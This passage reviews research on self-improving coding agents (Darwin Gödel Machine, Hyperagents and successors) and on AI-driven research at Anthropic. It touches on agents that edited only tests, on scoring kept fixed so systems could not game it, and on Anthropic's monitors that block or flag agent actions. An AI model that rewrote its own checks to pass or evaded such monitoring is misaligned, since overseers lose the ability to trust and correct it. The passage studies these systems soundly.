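The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls to a half after one working child, a third after two, and so on. The chance of picking a version is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here is how the rule would treat three invented agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
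|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system is almost three times as likely to pick B because B has no children yet. If A also had no children, its chance of being picked would be 61%. Even C has about a one in nine chance, so a useful idea in a weak version is not lost.

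### What stays fixed

The agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. It can't change the model's weights, the rules for keeping versions and choosing parents, or the tests. The procedure for generating improvement requests is also fixed, and people designed it for coding. *Hyperagents*, a later paper by Zhang and colleagues, says this limits the system's ability to improve itself at other kinds of work. The agent therefore controls only the part of its improver that turns a request into code.

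### Eighty rounds of testing

The experiment used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people have checked. In each task, the agent must fix a described fault in a public Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. Polyglot has 225 tasks in six programming languages, and most require the agent to write a single file from scratch.

Testing every child on every task would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. On SWE-bench, each child attempted 10 tasks, and the children that could still edit code attempted 50 more. A child that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt another 50.

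Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the code changes and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, about half of the modified agents could still edit code. The best version solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, an agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model.

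On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark could mean that the winning version was partly lucky on the small set.

The system selected its best version using the same tasks that produced its SWE-bench score, but luck can't explain a rise of 30 points. A score near 50% on 200 tasks would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that keeping the best result after 99 useless changes would then add only about nine points.

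Zhang and colleagues report one SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They ran the system three times on Polyglot, where testing was far cheaper, and its average score was 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot gain is repeatable, but we don't know how much SWE-bench results would vary between runs. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository links to all the model's logs, so other researchers can examine the runs in detail.

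### The changes it found

Several of the useful changes gave the agent finer control over files. New versions could view selected lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file.

A later version also checked for a common failure in which the agent submitted nothing or edited only the project's tests. When this happened, it restored the original files and tried again, up to three times. Other versions produced by the system wrote several solutions and used a model to choose the best, or took earlier attempts into account when making new ones.

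Some of this improvement comes from doing more work per task. The better versions generally cost more to run, although some expensive versions did badly. The starting agent did not get the same budget per task, so it is unclear how much the design itself helped.

In rounds 4 and 56, versions on the path to the final agent scored lower than their parents. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some weaker ancestors introduced features that led to large gains in their descendants.

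### Runs with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with some parts of the system removed or changed, to see which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for the small set.

| Condition | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
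| Archive, but always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the run where the starting agent wrote every change, the archive still grew and children still inherited their parents' changes. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain. Repeatedly proposing changes, testing them and building on the results was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, without the agent getting better at editing its own code.

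The remaining 11 points are evidence that improved versions also made better changes. Another sign is that 51.3% of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the changes.

This evidence has weaknesses. The full system cost more than twice as much as the run without self-improvement (about $10,000), probably because more of its children qualified for further testing. The gap on SWE-bench also comes from a single run of the full system. The comparison is not quite a swap test either, because the two runs produced different archives, so the improved agents and the starting agent were editing different code.

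The run without an archive made almost no progress. It replaced its agent with any child that could still edit code, even a much worse one, and could never return to an earlier version. A run that always edited the best version avoided that problem and raised the SWE-bench score to 39.7%. The full system scored about 10 points higher, which suggests that building on weaker versions also helps.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

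The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the starting agent with models it had not used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Polyglot was a held-out test for this agent, so the result shows that its changes were useful beyond SWE-bench.

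The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Its advantage on Polyglot nearly disappeared when both agents used another model. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Each difference is about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

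The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored slightly higher on Polyglot than the evolved agent with o3-mini (30.7%), so changing the model would have helped at least as much as the whole run did.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. When the system practised only on Python tasks, it produced an agent that did about as well in the other languages as one produced by practising on all six.

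### Is a better coder a better self-improver?

The system chooses parent agents partly by their test scores, assuming that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Sakana AI states this as a conclusion from the results. The idea is plausible because editing an agent is programming, but an agent could be good at fixing reported bugs and still be poor at writing tools that other versions can build on.

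Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether high-scoring versions have high-scoring descendants. After a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, they compared each version's own score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, a version's own score therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

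They proposed judging a version by its clade instead, which is the version together with all its descendants. A clade's score is the share of all its members' task attempts that succeeded. Suppose one version passed 4 of 10 tasks, while its children passed 26 of 40. Its clade score is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Another version passed 5 of 10, but its children passed only 7 of 40, so its clade score is 24%. The first version looks like the better parent, even though it passed fewer tasks itself.

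Wang and colleagues found that clade scores in their own system's runs had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best descendant's score. To keep the result being predicted out of the clade score, they left out each version's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant.

The mismatch matters when choosing a parent, but it does not show that coding skill has little effect on self-improvement. Every version in a run descends from the starting agent, which is usually one of the weakest, so the starting agent is credited with the best descendant of all. Other early versions also tend to have low scores and many descendants. This lowers the correlation even if versions that code well also make good changes. Noise in scores based on few tasks lowers it too. But children inherit their parents' code, which raises the correlation even if coding skill makes no difference to the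 quality of new changes. A swap test with several versions of different coding ability would separate these effects.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine around this idea, and it chooses parents by their clade scores. For each version, it draws a random number from a distribution based on the clade's successes and failures, then picks the version with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so versions that the system has hardly tested can still be picked.

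It also tests versions one task at a time and can stop testing a poor one early. It creates a new version whenever the number of test results, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing versions. This allows about 16 versions after 100 results and 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues compared the new Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine, giving each the same models, the same starting agent and 800 task attempts. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system scored 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they scored 30.5% and 27.1%, again about two tasks apart. These gaps are too small to show that the new system finds better agents.

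The savings in computing time were much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, without making them wait for each other, and not from choosing better parents. Other researchers have adopted the clade score, including in a system described in *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026).

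In a longer run with GPT-5 mini and 8,000 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 related tasks that it had not seen, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The human-designed SWE-agent, using the same model, solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the resulting agent.

### Learning from other branches

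Both systems base each change on one version's failure at one task. If one branch of the archive develops a good search tool and another develops a good way to run tests, no version has both unless one branch also develops what the other has.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by choosing two parents at a time and letting each read the other's code changes, task records and results. The system favours parents that score well and solve different tasks from other versions. Its best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools the team identified, while the best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine run with the same models combined five.

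Sharing also helped agents recover from faults. The team planted bugs in five agents, and those that could learn from a healthy partner repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five rounds for agents working alone.

The group system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. The two systems produced about the same number of versions at a similar cost, roughly $13,000 per system on SWE-bench.

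However, the SWE-bench scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks, but 71.0% is impossible with 60 tasks and is exactly 355 out of 500. Both runs also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two-thirds of the rounds, which explains part of their improvement.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and gives the agent two records to compare. The records may show how the same agent handled two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or how agents from different branches handled the same task. If only one of those agents succeeded, the difference may reveal what the other lacks. The system still uses single failures when it has nothing suitable to compare.

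Using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 task attempts, the Mendel system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both systems started at 68.3%. Mendel reached 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of three tasks.

The changes also helped on benchmarks that the system had not used. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7% on a subset of the harder SWE-bench Pro, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3% and 43.3% on the same tasks.

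When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between tasks, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7%. Without the comparison between branches, it fell to 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score, even though the system still had one of the new comparisons. Scores may therefore vary by several points from run to run, and the team acknowledges that cost limited the number of independent runs. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is more convincing than the lead on SWE-bench, but both need repeat runs.

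### What the gains are worth with current models

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum. Nearly all the listed results come from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that the SWE-bench website describes as a simple loop with no special tools or structure. It can only run commands, which makes it even simpler than the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, which also had a tool for editing files.

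Testing has also become cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $5.80 per task in the 2025 experiment, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scores 93.0% for about four cents per task. Some of the progress may come from models having trained on the benchmark's projects and their fixes, which are public. But better models have raised scores on this benchmark by far more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

The list also lets us compare two evolved scaffolds with a minimal one that uses the same model:

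| System | Final model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

In both cases, the evolved agent is at most one point ahead, which is within the noise on 500 tasks. The comparison is rough because the testers used different settings and limits, but it suggests that much of the measured gain came from fixing weaknesses in the starting agents. Like the minimal scaffold, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent in this run had only a command tool, but it scored 7.6 points lower. Two simple scaffolds can differ by almost as much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained in 8,000 task attempts.

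The Mendel system's transfer results suggest the same conclusion. The scaffold that evolved with Qwen raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Vals AI reports 77.4% for a model listed as DeepSeek V4 in the minimal scaffold, although the model version and tasks may differ.

Many of the changes found in 2025 have probably lost most of their value. A tool for replacing a few lines helps an agent that would otherwise overwrite the whole file, but current models can make these edits with ordinary commands. Changes such as making several attempts and choosing among them depend less on a model's particular weaknesses. They may still help on harder tasks, but they cost more to run.

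Scaffolds still matter for current models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits. The scaffold also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Improving scaffolds automatically could therefore still help with tasks that current models often fail, such as the long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0. A convincing experiment would start with a current model and a good ordinary scaffold, then compare the evolved agent on new tasks with an agent that spent the same money on repeated attempts instead.

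## Hyperagents: rewriting the procedure that makes the improvements

Getting better at programming may help the Darwin Gödel Machine edit its own code. A system that writes poems has no such advantage, because it could write better poems without getting better at finding faults in its own program. Zhang and colleagues designed Hyperagents to remove this limit, releasing it in March 2026 and revising it in November. Its agents can rewrite the procedure that produces their improvements, and one experiment directly tests whether the rewritten procedure is better.

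### One program with two parts

Hyperagents puts two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, such as judging a research paper, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. If the meta agent couldn't edit itself, its human-made design would limit the improvements it could find. Adding a third agent to improve the meta agent would create the same problem for the third agent, and so on without end.

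The starting version is deliberately crude. The task agent calls a frozen model once and returns its output. The meta agent can run commands and edit files, and it receives the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds remaining. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

Suppose the meta agent adds a file to record which changes helped. The new version inherits the file with the rest of the code and, if it runs, joins an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If the system later picks that version as a parent, that version's modified meta agent makes the next change and can use the record.

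The agents cannot change the model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly to stop the system from raising its score by altering the test. Liu and colleagues point out that some rules around the meta agent can stay fixed even when the meta agent itself is editable.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues did let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially chose at random. In all five runs, the agents soon adopted a standard method that favours high-scoring versions but gives a bonus to those with few children. The final agents had a median score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule that people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there is no sign that the agents found a better rule than their designers.

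Earlier systems could also edit parts of the procedure that improved them. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. It depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Hyperagents uses automatic tests for most of that work.

### Results beyond programming

Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times and reported medians. On the full Polyglot programming benchmark, Hyperagents raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

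They then had the system work on two other kinds of task together for 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a leading machine-learning conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a formula that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and the robot learns by trial and error to score highly. The agents practised by writing formulas for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Simply rewarding height makes the robot stand tall, but a better formula gets it to jump.

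The table gives scores on held-out tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hand-built baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
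| Hyperagents with the starting meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

With only five runs, an interval calculated this way is the range from the worst run to the best, so in both fields every run of the full system beat every run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine and of the two reduced versions of Hyperagents.

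The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates how much the agent learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers, so part of the early gain came from learning to format them correctly. Accepting nearly every paper, as one faulty version did during the runs, would have given an accuracy of about 50%.

The comparison with the hand-built baseline avoids this problem. In paper review, the baseline is the reviewer from the second version of The AI Scientist. The median Hyperagents run matched past decisions on eight more papers out of 100 than this reviewer did, though at least one run did worse. These scores don't measure the quality of a review, and the model may have seen some of the decisions in training. In robot design, all five runs beat the baseline, a formula that simply rewards height.

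Hyperagents' advantage over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either field. In the customised version, people had rewritten the system's instructions for finding improvements outside programming. Hyperagents did at least about as well without this help, which is useful, but five runs are too few to show whether it does better.

### What the meta agents added

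In the successful runs, the meta agents began to study earlier results instead of editing blindly. They wrote code to track scores across versions and warn when nearly all the answers were the same. They also used the number of rounds left to plan their edits, with large changes early and small repairs near the end.

In one run, the stored notes helped guide changes. Version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Version 64 was better balanced and judged 61% correctly. The next change overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. The meta agent recorded this history, blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" for making the reviewer too lenient, and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection.

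None of these habits is specific to reviewing papers. If they caused the improvement, a meta agent that had acquired them should also do better in a field it had never worked on.

### Measuring an improver

To test this, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k. A meta agent gets a starting task agent and may produce up to *k* new versions of it. The tester picks the version that scores best on validation tasks. Improvement@k is that version's score minus the starting agent's score on separate test tasks. The meta agent stays fixed, so the measure reflects how good it already is at improving other agents.

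Suppose a task agent starts with a test score of 20%, and a meta agent produces three new versions of it. The versions score 35%, 50% and 45% on the validation tasks and 33%, 44% and 47% on the test tasks. The second version has the best validation score, so improvement@3 is 44 − 20, or 24 points. The third version scores higher on the test, but picking it for that reason would mean the test was no longer held out.

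If another meta agent gains only nine points from the same start in three attempts, it is, on this evidence, the worse improver. The starting point has to be the same because raising a score from 70% to 80% is usually harder than raising it from 0% to 10%.

### From reviewing papers to grading mathematics

The new field was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader receives a problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a candidate's solution, and assigns one of four grades. From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, Zhang and colleagues took the agent whose descendants had improved most within a few steps and gave it 50 rounds to produce a grader.

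An agent from an earlier run contains both a task agent and a meta agent, and either could explain a good result. Zhang and colleagues therefore also transferred each part separately and reset the other to its starting version. They tested every combination with a meta agent that could not change during the 50 rounds.

| Part transferred | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
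| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Its worst run gained 0.55, while the best run with neither part transferred gained 0.13.

This is stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine provided that the improver got better, because the first and third rows of the table come from a swap test that kept the starting task agent and the number of rounds the same. The test also used a different field, so the new improver could not succeed by reusing what it had learned about papers or robots.

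However, the new improver was compared with a very weak baseline. The starting task agent again gave unreadable answers, and in most runs the starting meta agent never fixed this. Random guessing among the four grades would have scored about 25%, so the learned meta agents clearly did more than fix the format. But a plain prompt with the right format might have scored well above chance, and the experiment does not show how much of the 0.62 came from the format fix alone.

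The agents gained much less when they started from a good grader. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent an existing human-designed grader and ran it for 200 rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70% on the 100 test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the practice tasks. The researchers did not give the starting meta agent the same grader, so it is unclear whether the transferred one was any better at this harder task.

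The test also equalized only the number of rounds. A learned meta agent can call the model more often within a round, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Repeating the test with equal computation would show how much.

### One better improver or a series of them

Good's idea of runaway progress requires a whole series of better improvers, with gains that remain large enough to matter.

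In a longer test on mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Agents transferred from the earlier runs reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), while those that began with the crude initial version reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not statistically significant, and the transferred agents' early lead had largely disappeared. Transferred agents had reached 0.630 in only 50 rounds with their meta agents fixed, so 150 more rounds and the freedom to keep rewriting themselves added only 0.010.

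Progress in all the experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. They present self-accelerating progress as a possibility, but their results do not show that improvement was accelerating or could continue without limit.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In a swap test, an original improver and a rewritten one worked on the same agent with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. Over a longer run, rewriting the improver raised the final score and delayed the plateau but did not prevent it. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), efficiency gains stopped after one or two accepted changes.

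Researchers could test for acceleration by saving the meta agent every 20 rounds and measuring improvement@k for each saved version from the same starting point. A steady rise would show that the meta agent kept getting better at making improvements. If the score jumped once and then stayed level, the meta agent would have learned a few useful techniques, such as reading its own results, and then stopped improving.

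### Writing a better scaffold and making use of it

A score can rise because the improver wrote a better scaffold or because the agent used the scaffold better. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured these two abilities separately. They had one model attempt a series of tasks and another turn the records of those attempts into new skills, prompts or notes, then varied the two models independently.

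Which model wrote the updates made little difference. Seven models were compared on three benchmarks, and on each benchmark the average gains from the best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use stored instructions called skills, updates written by the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, while updates written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. In one task, an Opus agent kept failing because it left out a filtering step. Both models wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either one.

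Agents varied far more in how much they gained from the updates. The first two columns below come from SWE-bench Verified, and the last two show how agents used skills on SkillsBench.

| Model using the scaffold | Score before | Best gain, in points | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded skills followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
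| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

Models of middling ability gained the most on SWE-bench. The strongest already solved most of the tasks they were likely to solve, and the weakest often failed to open the new instructions or stopped following them partway through. Such failures may also explain why Flash-Lite got worse at Pokémon with a scaffold it had refined itself. The pattern holds less clearly on SkillsBench, where Haiku gained 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B only 1.1.

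These results are compatible with Hyperagents, where changing the improver made an enormous difference, because the two studies changed different parts of the improver. Lin and colleagues compared models that all used the same ready-made procedure for writing updates. Zhang and colleagues kept the same model and changed the procedure, starting from one with almost no guidance. Together, the studies suggest that a sound procedure may matter more than a stronger model, at least for short additions such as skills and notes.

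### One scaffold for five kinds of work

Writing a whole scaffold is harder than adding a note to one. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models a 49-line scaffold. Each model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks covering command-line work, general assistance, office documents, banking support and software repair. Running in the same scaffold, the model then read the complete records of its attempts and edited the scaffold's code. It repeated this for five rounds, with new tasks each time.

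Xu tested the final scaffolds on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks and compared them with Codex or Claude Code, which engineers had built.

| Model | 49-line scaffold | Self-written scaffold | Change (95% interval) | Engineers' scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +4.9 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
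| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

The two stronger models matched the engineers' scaffolds after five rounds, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in three separate runs. Sol's scaffold also raised the model's average score by 12.5 points on five benchmarks it had not practised on. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The 49-line scaffold had often crashed there because search results were too long for the model to process, and the new one shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, much of the improvement came from repairing an obvious weakness in the starting agent.

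Luna's failure shows that models can differ greatly in their ability to write updates when the job is hard enough. Luna wrote code that deleted old messages, sometimes including the user's request, when a conversation grew long. Its agents then took longer because they had lost information they needed. Luna wrongly attributed the delay to pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Timeouts rose from 6% of runs to 31%.

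Xu accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored higher than the old one. This lowered even Sol's performance. After two more rounds of practice in a new field, Sol added a rule that made one category of general-assistance tasks impossible, and its score on the general-assistance benchmark fell from 47% to 38%.

The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) checks its changes and rejects those that improve one set of tasks at the expense of another. Its final scaffolds raised scores on both practice and held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, the check appears to use the held-out tasks too, so the gains on them may be somewhat overstated.

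## Agents doing AI research inside the companies that build them

Hyperagents rewrites the code around a model that never changes. At the companies that train the strongest models, agents also help produce the next model, so the improvement goes into new weights. This is closer to the feedback process that Good described, although people still direct it. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, which includes figures Anthropic has published on how much of its research Claude does and an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

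### How agents help to build the next model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data if it saw the data in a different order. An agent writes the code, trains several small models with and without the change, and reports the results. People then decide whether to include the change in the next large training run, which can take months. The agents then switch to the finished model and start work on its successor.

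This loop is much slower than scaffold editing, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks. The loop is also harder to study, because no company is likely to train its largest model twice just to measure the agents' effect.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, early chatbots wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their files, later agents edited whole files, and current agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

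### Code written and work led by Claude

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. They increasingly direct and review the agents' work instead of writing code line by line.

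Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and separate Claude graders rated the AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The graders rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

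The result depends heavily on how the graders distinguish collaborating from leading. They rated more than 90% of the work as collaboration or higher, so a slightly looser standard for leading could move many tasks into the "led" group. Grading by Claude could also bias the result, since a model may overrate what models contribute.

Neither figure measures how fast the research advances. Agents may write longer code than people would, or code for experiments not worth running. Coding is also only part of the job. If engineers spend half their time on it and agents make that half 45 times as fast, the whole job becomes less than twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

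Code output tracks progress only loosely, as the company's own figures show. In June, it put engineers' output at eight times the 2021–2025 level. Its later figure was 45 times, and although the baseline was different, nothing else suggests that research sped up fivefold over the summer. The share of work led by AI is also a weak measure of progress, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without finishing it any sooner than people did.

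Anthropic also reported how it oversees its agents. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. People may set the goals and approve the main results, but they see very few of the steps in between.

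### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most direct public evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

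The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025, including those of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

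| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR said that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone are consistent with almost no speed-up or with a nearly threefold one.

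METR's overall judgement, which was not unanimous, also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

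METR's independence had other limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a model can grade. It may not extend to deciding which experiment to try next or when to abandon an idea. Agents made these decisions badly in the tests of open-ended research.

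### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

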